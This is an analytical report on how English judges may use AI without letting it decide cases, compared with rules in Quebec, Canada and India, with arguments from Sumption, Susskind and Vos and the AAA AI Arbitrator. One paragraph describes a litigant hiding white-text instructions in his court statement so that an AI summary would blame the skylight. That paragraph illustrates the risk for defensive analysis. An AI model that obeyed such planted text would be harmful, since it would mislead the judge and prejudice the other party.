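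Training fills some of the gap. The Judicial College offers a library of ready-made Copilot prompts, and at the end of April it was about to begin a series of online courses, starting with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). The library can help considerably in keeping judges to permitted uses of AI, if its prompts have Copilot list the issues in dispute but never resolve them.

### How the line compares with the guidance's task lists

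The October 2025 guidance sorts tasks by how well AI does them, while the position statement focuses on whose job they are. The two approaches give the same result for the clearest cases. The guidance lists summarising long texts and handling emails, memoranda and notes of meetings as tasks where AI is useful, and the judges have piloted AI for the same kinds of work. It also lists suggesting topics for a presentation, which has nothing to do with deciding cases.

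They are harder to reconcile on legal research, where the guidance discourages using AI. It calls AI a "poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify", but allows that AI may remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. In Reid's case, the judge may half remember a rule that a homeowner who gives the builder no chance to put things right can recover only what the repair would have cost the builder. Asking Copilot for the name of the leading case and then reading it in a proper law report would follow that advice, but using Copilot to learn a rule the judge had never heard of would not.

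As Scottish Legal News reports it, the statement's list of forbidden uses does not rule out research as such. Finding a precedent is different from deciding what it means for the case. The guidance's objection to AI research is about reliability, and a tool that searches an authoritative database and links every answer to the source judgment would meet most of that objection.

The government already plans something like this. According to its June press release, the Crown Court assistants will help with "research and case analysis", which sounds very close to the two tasks the guidance advises against. The press release describes them as tools for legal professionals and staff, but Scottish Legal News reported that judges would also have them, like a digital paralegal. The ministry will first test them in tightly controlled conditions. If judges get them, either the steering group will have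 to approve a use that the judiciary's guidance discourages, or the judges will have to revise the guidance.

The guidance's warning about weak legal analysis concerns public chatbots, so it may not cover Copilot, a private tool. But the statement's ban on displacing judicial reasoning covers private tools too. A judge who simply adopted an AI's analysis of Marsh's duty of care would breach that ban, even if the analysis were excellent.

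### A £4,000 claim from filing to judgment

Reid might begin by asking a chatbot. Birss tried this in April with a very similar problem, telling public ChatGPT that a builder had broken his window while fixing his kitchen. The response was that he could potentially sue, and it covered negligence, contract, possible remedies, writing to the builder and asking about insurance, and using the small claims procedure. The position statement does not apply to Reid's use of AI, and the guidance only has judges remind litigants that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

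Once the claim reaches the court, many possible uses of AI are fairly easy to classify as support or decision-making. The table assumes that the judge uses an approved tool and checks the result.

| Stage | Use of AI | Side of the line | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Check that the claim form is complete | Support | This is administrative work, and staff can correct a mistake |
| Before the hearing | List the quotation, payments, emails and invoices by date | Support | The judge can compare each entry with the file |
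| Before the hearing | Decide whether to admit Marsh's late photographs | Decision | The choice is a matter of discretion |
| Hearing | Transcribe what Reid and Marsh say | Support | The judge hears them in person and can go back to the recording |
| After the hearing | Say whether Reid made the telephone call | Decision | This is an assessment of evidence |
| After the hearing | Work out a year's interest at 8% on £3,100 | Support | The judge has already fixed the sum, the rate and the period, so only the arithmetic (£248) is left |
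| Judgment | Find contradictions in the finished judgment | Support | The judge has already decided and can ignore the suggestions |
| Judgment | Put the result into plainer English for the parties | Support | The judge can check that the meaning is the same |
| Judgment | Order Marsh to pay, with no judge deciding the claim | Decision | The system would determine the outcome |

A summary that leaves out one side of a factual dispute is harder to classify as support or decision-making. Suppose the judge asks Copilot to summarise the file, and it writes that Reid reported the leak in January and Marsh did not return. Summarising is a permitted task, and the judge did not ask for an opinion on the evidence. But omitting Marsh's denial settles the main factual dispute in Reid's favour. If the repair would have cost Marsh only £1,500, the omission could cost him £2,500.

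The omission does no harm if the judge reads Marsh's statement, as the guidance requires. If the judge relies on the summary alone, the software has replaced the judge's assessment of the evidence, even if nobody intended it to. Whether a summary is support or a breach therefore depends on how the judge uses it, so the steering group cannot settle the matter by approving or rejecting summaries in general.

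A dishonest litigant could also cause the omission. The guidance warns of "white text", meaning text that people cannot see on the page but a computer can read. Marsh could hide a line in his statement instructing any AI system to name the skylight as the cause of the leak. Turning off web access would not help, because the instruction would be in the court's own file. A judge who read only the visible page would see nothing wrong with Marsh's statement, but might notice that the summary blamed the skylight with more certainty than the evidence supported.

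It is also unclear whether looking for contradictions in the parties' evidence counts as support or decision-making. Birss has Copilot look for inconsistencies in his own finished judgments, and a judge could ask it to do the same with Reid's statement. It might find that she dates the call to 14 January while her phone bill lists it on the 16th. Pointing out the two dates is useful clerical work, but concluding from them that she is unreliable is the judge's job. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because a long list of Reid's slips and a short list of Marsh's may make it seem that Reid is lying, when perhaps she just wrote a longer statement. If the list includes a serious point that neither side has raised, the judge would also need to give both sides a chance to answer it.

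A suggested damages figure usually includes several decisions as well as arithmetic. The second firm's £4,000 bill might include £900 for thicker insulation that the old roof never had. If the judge finds Marsh liable and decides that he should not pay for the improvement, any calculator can subtract the £900 to get £3,100. Asking Copilot what Reid should receive is different, because the answer depends on who caused the leak, whether she rang, and whether the insulation counts as an improvement.

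Some software might offer a figure automatically and leave the judge free to change it. The judge would still make the order, so the "final determinations" HMCTS refers to would remain the judge's. But people tend to settle close to a number they have already seen, and the software's number may be partly a matter of chance. Birss told the solicitors that these systems "will not answer the same question in the same way every time", so a second attempt might produce £3,400. A figure that arrives before the judge has formed a view is probably on the forbidden side of the line, because it is meant to do the judge's assessment in advance. A figure used afterwards to check the judge's own sum is much less troubling.

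Drafting the reasons is the most important unclear case. If the judge has decided every issue and written notes on why, software that turns the notes into readable paragraphs does roughly what a judicial assistant might do. If the judge types only that Reid wins and asks for reasons, the judge has chosen the outcome but the software has supplied the reasoning, which the statement forbids. Using software this way also removes a benefit Lord Justice Henry described in *Flannery*, that having to give reasons makes a judge think harder.

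Much of a written judgment lies between these two. This part sets out who the parties are, what each claims, how the case reached court and what the relevant law is. Drafting this background is mostly summarising, with the same risk of losing a denial. According to Law360, Birss said in May that he knew of no judge who had AI write judgments entirely, and described his own checks on finished judgments as "not judging the case". But immigration judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Copilot for "preparing hearings and writing decisions", according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. That phrase could mean tidying the background or composing the reasons why an asylum seeker's account is not credible, and only the first is clearly allowed.

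The temptation to use AI for more is strongest where judges have a lot to write. Eastern Eye reports a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year before, and those appeals normally need full written reasons. AI would save much less writing in Reid's case, because a district judge hearing a small claim usually announces the decision and gives short reasons aloud at the end of the hearing.

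## The view that only a human may judge

A later lead judge could withdraw the ban on AI decisions. Some people want a permanent ban because they think a person must make a court's decisions, however accurate machines become. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, argued for this in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026, four months before the position statement came out.

### Empathy and judgement

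Sumption thinks AI can be invaluable in helping a judge through the huge volume of documents in a complex fraud case, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He objects to AI replacing judges because it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings". He says judges apply logic, but their impressions of people and their moral and emotional responses also matter. He therefore wants judges to check AI material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as for accuracy.

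Sumption would allow roughly what the position statement allows, but he gives a reason that is meant to last. How long it lasts depends partly on the technology, because it relies on machines being unable to empathise.

Empathy also matters more in some cases than in others. A judge sentencing a carer who stole from her employer has to understand fear and temptation to decide how much to blame her. In Anna Reid's claim over her leaking roof, empathy might help the judge see why a homeowner would keep no note of a phone call, but it can't show whether the skylight caused the leak. Empathy can also mislead judges, who swear to decide without affection or ill will, because people tend to feel more for those who resemble them.

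Richard Susskind, a professor who has written about law and technology for 45 years, thinks this approach is confused. He sees judgement as the human way of handling uncertainty, and thinks the important question is whether machines can handle uncertainty too. He is sure they can, because they draw on far more data than one person's experience. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes him comparing the question of whether AI can make judgements to "asking whether submarines can swim". He expects generative AI to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, and thinks keeping a human involved will then be more likely to make results worse. He also expects software that detects and expresses human-like emotions to help administer family law.

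Susskind was writing about lawyers, and his argument is weaker for judges. A client who wants a will needs only a sound one, whoever or whatever drafts it. But in court somebody usually loses, and the main thing a court can offer the loser is a fair process. English law already treats the process as important in itself, as *Sussex Justices* shows. Susskind accepts that society may regard human involvement in criminal law as "intrinsically important". Defenders of a permanent ban would say that it is intrinsically important in other cases too.

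### Being answerable to the person judged

A better argument for a permanent ban is that someone has to take moral responsibility for the decision. A court can take away a person's liberty, home or children, and whoever orders that should have considered the case and be prepared to answer for the result. The engineers and officials behind an AI judge could answer for how it works in general, but none of them would have considered each case. If a machine rejected Reid's account of the phone call, she could complain about the system, but no person would have disbelieved her.

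English juries are a problem for this argument. Jurors decide the most serious criminal cases without giving reasons, the law forbids them to reveal their discussions, and they have no superior to answer to. If that is acceptable, a judgment can be fair even when nobody can demand an explanation from those who made it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make an argument that fits juries better. They expect that as the technology improves, it will be less convincing to claim that humans catch machines' mistakes. They argue instead that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be the defendant next year, but a machine never could. This is probably the best basis for a permanent ban, because it would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

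The argument still does not cover every case. An immigration judge who is a British citizen will never face removal from the country, so the roles in an asylum appeal are not really reversible. Many civil claims are between companies. And if two people would both rather have a free answer next week than a hearing in a year, it is not obvious why democratic equality should require the hearing. The argument works best for criminal trials, which is also where Susskind makes his concession.

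### What 12 UK judges said

In 2025, researchers asked 12 serving judges about AI in three one-hour focus groups, one online and two in London. Five of the judges were from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the County Court. Two researchers led each discussion, asking first how the judges worked without AI and then what it might do for them. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* describes the results, which first appeared in a 2025 conference paper, and quotes the judges anonymously.

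The Supreme Court justices were firmest about writing their own judgments. One said that nobody else would write any part of a judgment he or she handed down. A judicial assistant might do research or prepare a chronology, but the justice would still consult the cases and documents directly. Another participant could not imagine AI replacing most of this writing, partly because the judges enjoy writing in their own style.

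One judge's deeper reason was that writing "the clever bit" of a judgment is how a judge thinks through the result, whereas AI seems to work by prediction. Solovey and colleagues connect this with an old dispute in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as predictions of what the courts will do. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that this description suits a bad man who wants to avoid trouble, but not someone who wants to know what the law requires and is willing to do it.

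Judges are more like Hart's second person. If they asked only what other judges would probably decide, they could not tell when the others had been wrong. This is another problem with applying Susskind's argument to judges, since predicting what a court will do is a large part of a lawyer's job but not of a judge's. But AI may not be limited to predicting in this sense. A system trained to predict words can still produce an argument that an established line of cases is mistaken, and a judge can assess that argument on its merits.

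Some of the judges would let AI do much of their writing. One complained that the facts, the statute, the case law and the parties' arguments take up three-quarters of an English judgment, and wanted AI to write all of that so that the judge could add the decision. Another thought AI could save 10% of his or her time by reading the paperwork and suggesting "what the right answer is".

The judges were more reluctant to let AI find facts at trial. One judge, who mostly hears County Court cases, placed this "very much on the human side of the boundary". An appeal judge can more safely let AI set out the facts, because the trial judge has already decided them.

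Several judges thought people get something from a human hearing besides the result. One described the "catharsis" of a trial, after which losers can say they had a fair hearing and move on even if they still disagree. Another imagined society deciding, as a matter of human rights, that only a person may take children away from their family, even if AI would make those decisions better. This is very close to an argument for a permanent ban, but only for one kind of decision. The judges also recognised that attitudes might change if people spent 15 years living with AI decisions in other parts of life.

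Few of the quoted remarks support a ban covering every case. One judge contrasted prison and care proceedings with a £500 dispute over a used car, where a "cheap and cheerful AI tool" might do. Another thought human involvement did harm in most sentencing for minor offences, because it let judges' own preferences affect the sentence.

The most common reply to the view that only people should judge is that humans are inconsistent, and here judges made it themselves. One pointed out that five Supreme Court justices are more likely to be right than one. Solovey and colleagues add research suggesting that the weather, sports results and the time of day can influence judges. But a judge also asked how anyone could tell that AI had done better on a question that had split the Supreme Court three to two. It would be just as hard to show that AI had done worse, so hard legal questions offer little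 support for arguments from accuracy on either side. Experiments on simpler cases, where researchers can measure errors, are more useful.

The study is too small to show how common any of these opinions are. Whittaker, in *How does the UK judiciary perceive AI for judicial work?*, points out that the group does not represent the whole judiciary. Eleven of the 12 judges sat in the High Court or above. No magistrates or tribunal judges took part, although they decide far more cases than the High Court does. The group also included five Supreme Court justices, whom the position statement does not cover because the Lady Chief Justice is not responsible for them. Judges who volunteer to discuss AI may be unusually interested in it. The remarks are also anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether two of them came from the same person.

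A representative survey of Portuguese judges, which Solovey and colleagues cite, found a similar division. The respondents were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI that would work like a judge's clerk.

### Rules in Canada and India

Quebec's courts have gone furthest in adopting the view that only humans may judge. In March 2026 *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used AI. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), this added urgency among judges who were already working on rules. On 4 September the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts announced joint guidelines.

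The heads of the four courts declare in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* that judging is an exclusively human act and that no judge may delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, however sophisticated. Their reasons are close to Sumption's. They write that AI has no judgment or conscience, is not accountable to anyone and can't understand the human context of a case, while judging requires respecting dignity and exercising moral responsibility.

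Under the guidelines, judges should not use AI for any of the following:

- legal reasoning on the substance of a case
- analysing the facts, or assessing evidence and credibility
- determining the outcome
- drafting any part of the reasons or the order

Judges may cautiously use AI for minor tasks, such as building a chronology from facts they have already identified, finding information in a particular document or writing strictly descriptive summaries of testimony.

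Under the Quebec courts' approach to summaries, AI may help to report who said what and in what order, but only a judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. This is easier to apply than the English ban on "displacing" a judge's assessment. If a summary of Tom Marsh's statement left out his denial that Reid had phoned, it would fail the Quebec test whether or not the judge later read the statement. But any useful summary leaves something out, so a strictly descriptive one may have to be nearly as long as the original.

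Quebec is also stricter about draft judgments. Judges there should not put one into an AI tool, even to correct the language. Birss, by contrast, has a secure chatbot check his finished judgments, Law360 reported. The difference is partly that Quebec's courts have no approved, secure AI tool of their own. They say that if they get one, they will take it into account when they review the guidelines.

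The Quebec guidelines are firmly worded, but they are recommendations. The attached eight-step checklist, which includes a check that judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the AI tool, is optional. The courts plan to revise the guidelines periodically, so the permitted tasks may change, but they promise to preserve the primacy of human judgment at all times.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, bases its rule on the judge's office. The first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) bars judges from delegating decisions to a "law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program, regardless of their capabilities". The rule excludes human clerks as well as computer programs, so its principle is that only the person who holds the judge's office may judge.

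Like the argument from legal authority for the English ban, this principle would no longer hold if a legislature changed the law. Felsky and Eltis warned that a government might, with the best of intentions, erode the jurisdiction of independent courts by introducing an AI-powered system for resolving disputes to reduce backlogs.

The council published a second edition on 20 October 2026, eleven days after the English position statement. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the council now encourages judges to use AI to support the administration of justice, and that an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Individual judges will not normally have to disclose their use of AI, but courts should be ready to explain which tools they use and how they control them. Sumption wants courts to be transparent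 about any use of AI.

Judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal and Superior Court are federally appointed, so within seven weeks they received two sets of guidelines, one that expressly does not encourage AI use and one that does. Canada's Federal Court has taken another position, that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. That position is hard to reconcile with the view that AI must never make rulings.

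India's Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that would apply to every court in the country and to tribunals. As a general rule, the draft bars courts from reaching an outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). A judge who gave some weight to a machine's recommended sentence would not be relying on the machine alone, but Regulation 20 seems to rule this out too by forbidding the use of AI to reach judgments, pass sentence or determine whether a witness is credible. The draft allows AI for legal research, summaries, translation and scheduling, with approval and human supervision.

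The Supreme Court of India appears not to have adopted these regulations yet. It called the text a "preliminary draft" in *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026), and later in June it extended the time for comment. Even after adoption, the rules would take effect only on dates set by the Chief Justice of India and the chief justices of the High Courts, as Conventus Law explains. They would then be regulations, unlike the English policy or the Quebec recommendations.

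The English wording is closest to the Canadian council's because, according to Scottish Legal News, it makes judges responsible for decisions. Neither press account of the position statement mentions conscience or empathy, or calls judging an exclusively human act. Neither mentions an exception to the promise of review, whereas Quebec's courts rule out any change to the main principle. Sumption could accept the English judges' current position, but he would probably want them to say that it will never change.

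### Whether people would accept a machine's decision

Sumption also makes a testable claim. He says people will not accept losing to a machine "as readily as they will accept" losing to a human being. If he is right, replacing judges with machines might make people less willing to obey court orders, even if the decisions were more accurate.

Experiments from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 partly support him. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants in total. The participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complicated cases. This fits both Sumption's emphasis on empathy and the view of several focus-group judges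 that a human matters more in some cases than in others.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, is less favourable to a permanent ban. In two experiments, people rated the same proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI. But the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. An AI that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The preference for humans also seemed to come more from a belief that human judges were accurate and thorough than from doubts that a machine would let the parties speak or understand their point of view.

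If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate, evidence that machines were more accurate could reduce that preference. Both studies are also old for this subject. Most participants would have had little experience of AI that could hold a conversation or explain a decision, and their attitudes may have changed in either direction since.

Hypothetical cases are also a limited guide to how people behave after losing real ones. Someone who reads about an imaginary dispute has no money or liberty at stake and hasn't waited a year for a hearing. The English system that sets instalments for admitted debts handles real cases, but its users have already accepted that they owe the money. The lack of complaints therefore shows little about how Marsh would react if a machine ruled that he had lied.

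Sumption's wording also covers decisions that only "seem to come from a machine". A judge who reached a decision alone could lose the parties' confidence if they suspected AI had written it. One focus-group judge similarly worried that the public might think judges were "just rubber-stamping a machine's answer". A ban on AI decisions would not remove that suspicion, because people outside the courtroom can't see how much a judge relied on a permitted tool.

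Another member of the focus groups suggested an experiment that would randomly assign half the judges to get help from AI and compare how often each group's decisions were appealed. A colleague objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Solovey and colleagues recommend that any such trial also ask litigants whether they were satisfied and thought the process fair. Those answers should come much sooner than the appeal figures, since researchers could ask the parties as soon as each case ended.

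## The view that machines should decide some routine cases

Sir Geoffrey Vos thinks that many people with small disputes will choose to risk losing to a machine, because it will cost so much less than a judge. He set out this view as Master of the Rolls, in a lecture to Scottish judges and lawyers in Edinburgh on 30 April, five months before the position statement came out. Lord Sumption doubts that people will accept losing to a machine.

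### The economic argument

Vos (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that basic economics will inevitably lead to routine judicial decisions being "informed or directed by machines". He expects dedicated programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. At first, courts will use them only if both parties agree. Litigants will then discover that a machine answers routine legal questions far more quickly and cheaply, and their agreement will "rapidly become automatic".

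Vos has expressed this view several times, more as a forecast than a recommendation. Legal Futures' *Vos* reported his prediction that people would come to accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes" on economic grounds. *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reported that he said again in Sydney in August 2026 that AI would inevitably play a part in deciding cases.

His examples from abroad are weaker than the forecast. He told the Edinburgh audience that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already make extensive use of AI to inform their decisions. But a judge who reads an AI's suggestion first still makes the decision, so these examples show that courts want help with their caseloads, not that they will let AI decide cases.

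The economic argument also explains better why one party would agree to a machine decision than why both would. Anna Reid, who wants £4,000 from her builder, Tom Marsh, for her leaking roof, would probably like an answer next week. If Marsh expects to lose, he may prefer to wait a year. At 8% interest the delay would cost him at most £320, and if he is short of cash he might consider that a cheap loan. Machine decisions by consent would work best where both sides honestly disagree and both want a quick answer.

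Vos also argues from fairness. When Parliament created the modern court system in 1873, he said, it provided justice only for the wealthy members of a much smaller population. People now expect the poorest to have the same access as the richest. He estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have some kind of civil dispute every year, including those with utility companies and over eBay purchases. Judges could never hear more than a small fraction of them. He has been building an online "Digital Justice System" to direct people to legal information, advice and ways of resolving their disputes, but he did not say it would include a machine judge.

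He also believes that younger people do not share older lawyers' hostility to machine decisions, and see no reason why justice must come from "ageing humans" in dusty courtrooms. The lecture cites research on where people get their news, but none on whether young litigants would accept an AI's verdict. Young people may well be keener on quick online solutions, as he says, but those who like a quick refund process might not accept a machine's ruling that they had lied.

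### The conditions

Vos would not let courts start using machines to decide cases now. He said people and businesses should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after Parliament has changed the law following a mature and careful debate. He stressed consent again in Sydney. In a May 2025 lecture at Durham, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he had also asked whether the European Convention on Human Rights should be amended to protect people in what he calls the machine age.

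He is stricter about courts than about government offices because a court is usually the last place to challenge a decision. A department might use AI to calculate someone's pension, and a pensioner who thinks the figure is wrong can challenge it before a judge. If a machine decided that challenge too, the pensioner might have no person left to appeal to. This suggests that Vos's scheme suits disputes between private parties better than appeals against the state, where an official's software may already have made the decision under appeal.

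He gave five reasons why people will still matter, which he had first presented to law lecturers in Exeter. He said human judges will surely have to make the final appellate decisions about basic legal rights, and develop legal principles as society changes. He also said that people need time and help to understand and accept a machine's decision, and that confidence in the system matters as much as the precise outcomes. His last reason, that lawyers will have to explain a complicated world to their clients, is really about the future of lawyers.

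The condition about appeals offers less protection than it seems to. Vos said at the Old Bailey in February that human judges must be "central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). For a £4,000 claim, the first decision is nearly always the final one. The loser generally needs permission to appeal, and the appeal judge normally reviews the decision for mistakes instead of hearing the evidence again. If a program rejected Reid's account of the phone call, a human judge might never consider whether she was telling the truth. To prevent that, Parliament would have to give the loser a right to a fresh hearing, as debtors have when they object to the computer's instalment order.

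Vos's forecast also conflicts with his conditions. Someone who agrees automatically, as people agree to a website's terms, is not knowingly giving up a right. If agreement becomes a habit as quickly as Vos predicts, his safeguard will weaken as the scheme succeeds.

### Damages for personal injury

Vos's main example comes from a French report on AI and civil justice by academics at Le Club des Juristes, a legal think tank. The report recommends that the use of algorithms, including AI, "should also be considered in compensation litigation", such as personal injury claims. Vos says it treats calculating damages as very much a mechanical exercise once the machine has access to every relevant recent court decision.

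The example is good because courts already try to treat similar injuries alike. English judges consult published guidelines that give a range of figures for each type of injury, and since 2021, regulations have fixed the sums for most minor whiplash injuries from road accidents. A program given every past award for a broken ankle could probably place a new case in the range at least as consistently as judges in different towns do.

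But compensation for the injury itself is often the smaller part of a serious claim. If a scaffolder breaks an ankle and says he can never work at height again, the judge has to decide whether to believe him, which doctor's forecast to prefer, and whether he would otherwise have become a foreman. Past awards are little help with any of these questions. They can also be wrong, and a program trained on a generation of low awards would keep making low awards. The French justice ministry began developing DataJust, an algorithm for personal injury compensation, in 2020 and abandoned it in early 2022.

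The recommendation that Vos quotes is also more cautious than his use of it. It is that courts should consider algorithms in compensation cases, which leaves open whether an algorithm would suggest a figure to the judge, help the parties settle, or make the award. Helping the parties settle may be the most promising use, because it would not take any power from judges. Insurers and claimants' solicitors already agree damages in most injury claims without a trial, and a reliable estimate that both sides could see might help them do so sooner.

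### The lecture and the position statement

If Reid and Marsh both asked the County Court to let a program settle their dispute, Vos would eventually allow it. A judge who followed the position statement would have to refuse, because the statement bars AI from determining outcomes, and neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions an exception for parties who agree.

Vos's forecast and the position statement also differ on AI that only informs a decision. Suppose a program tells the judge, before the judge has formed a view, that the scaffolder's ankle injury is worth £18,000. Vos's forecast includes this kind of help for routine cases, and doesn't make it depend on the parties' consent. The position statement probably forbids it. This disagreement may matter sooner than the one about machine judges, because courts could buy such a program without waiting for Parliament.

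The two documents are consistent on most other points. Like Birss, Vos thinks a machine could decide cases only after legislation. Parliament has passed no such law, so AI decisions do not currently meet Vos's own conditions. His lecture is about what justice systems should prepare for, while the statement governs what judges do in the meantime. Vos was still Master of the Rolls when the judiciary published the statement, and he could have agreed with all of it without contradicting his Edinburgh lecture.

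The lecture also has less authority than the position statement, which sets out the view of the judiciary as an institution. Judiciary of Scotland's *Sir Geoffrey Vos delivers Judicial Institute Lecture on AI and the Judiciary* (2026) includes a notice that published speeches give a judge's personal views unless otherwise stated, so a litigant could not rely on the lecture to show that English judges had accepted machine decisions in principle.

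Vos and the position statement both appeal to the rule of law, but Vos said in a March 2026 speech, which he summarised in Edinburgh, that it is really about protecting private citizens against abuse of power by the state. On that definition, a machine does little harm to the rule of law if two neighbours choose it to settle an argument about a fence, but could do a great deal if a ministry runs it to decide tax appeals. According to press reports, the position statement treats both cases the same way.

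The statement provides no way to hold the debate that Vos calls urgent. He wants society, and lawyers in particular, to work out which decisions AI may take and which it never should. The judges have promised to review their approach, but they would do so themselves. Birss shares Vos's worry about access to justice. Rose quotes him as saying that, as Master of the Rolls, he wants to think about how civil justice can remain accessible to individuals and small businesses.

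### Backlogs and the ministers' plans

Long queues make a quick machine decision more attractive. The Crown Court had almost 80,000 open cases at the end of September 2025, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. In the county courts, small claims that went to trial in early 2025 took nearly 50 weeks on average to get there. Eastern Eye reported a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber.

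The worst of these queues are for cases that don't fit Vos's proposal. Crown Court juries decide whether people are guilty of serious crimes, which is not routine. Asylum appeals are against the government and often depend on whether the judge believes the appellant's account of persecution. Only the small claims queue contains many of the low-value private disputes he has in mind.

Even there, a shortage of judges is only part of the problem. In July 2025 the House of Commons Justice Committee described the County Court as dysfunctional and criticised its reliance on paper and outdated technology. A court that loses letters needs a better filing system more urgently than a machine judge. But better filing would still leave Reid waiting for a courtroom and a judge to be free, and a machine that decided the claim on the documents would remove that wait.

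AI may itself make the queues longer. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) writes as a Californian judge with about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time. A typical federal judge has roughly 350 cases and several clerks. Schwartz expects people to file more claims and motions as AI makes them cheaper to write, so that every saving for litigants adds to the courts' work. Lord Briggs predicts a similar rise in England.

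Schwartz wants courts to discuss openly whether AI should take a more direct part in judging, including by proposing analyses or rulings. Even with this caseload, though, Schwartz would leave every final decision to a human judge and warns against "rubber-stamped recommendations". A heavy caseload therefore does not lead everyone to Vos's conclusion. Schwartz also mentions the older remedy of hiring more judges and staff, which California needs whatever happens with AI.

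British ministers have not proposed letting machines decide cases, although they have a financial reason to like the idea, because their budget pays for the courts. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court and AI tools for judges to help reduce record backlogs. The ministry ruled out any role for AI in judicial decision-making, and the justice minister Sarah Sackman's answer to Parliament in March was about transcription.

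These plans could still change how judges decide, because an AI assistant that analyses the evidence and identifies the main issues has some influence over what the judge looks at first. But Lammy's announcement is consistent with the position statement's approach, and ministers have not joined Vos in predicting that a machine will replace the judge in routine cases.

### An AI arbitrator that needs both sides' consent

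In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private person, the arbitrator, settle their dispute and to accept the result as binding. Because the arbitrator's power comes from that agreement, arbitration is an obvious place to try machine decisions by consent. The American Arbitration Association, which has administered arbitrations for about a century, began offering an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles only construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents, without live witnesses.

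The software learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards and from examples that experts had labelled, according to American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*. A case proceeds as follows, by the account in American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. Both parties opt in, then submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
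2. The AI summarises each side's claims and exhibits, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. It writes an overview of the whole case with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties comment on it.
4. It summarises and analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give the AI feedback on its analysis.
5. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

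Despite the product's name, a person makes the decision. The parties check the AI's description of their case, whereas most litigants do not get to check the work of a judge's assistant. But they do not see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed the draft. A district judge who worked this way would probably breach the English position statement, because the software would produce a reasoned result before the judge had reached one.

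The American Arbitration Association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures do not appear to come from real disputes. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The AI Arbitrator had still not produced its first award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association also said cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a cut of at least 40%, about twice the advertised time saving.

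Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the rule that both sides must consent. Four months is also a short time to test the product, and most construction contracts in dispute by then would have predated it. Still, the result does not support Vos's expectation that people will quickly take the cheaper option. This option was cheaper and included a human arbitrator, but apparently no two parties had taken a case through to an award.

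The association now sells a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses one side's papers to predict how an arbitrator might decide. The association hopes the simulator will make parties more comfortable with AI. But the simulator could also make parties less likely to agree to the AI Arbitrator, because a company that loses in the simulation has a good reason to refuse and hope for a better result from a person.

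A fully automated arbitration award may not be binding even if the parties consented to it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg it was questionable whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI.

Some of the trouble so far has come from alleged AI use that the parties had not agreed to. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a claimant accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but the federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too much on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. People who agreed to have a person decide their dispute have a fair complaint if an AI decided it instead,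 whether or not they would have accepted an AI they had chosen.

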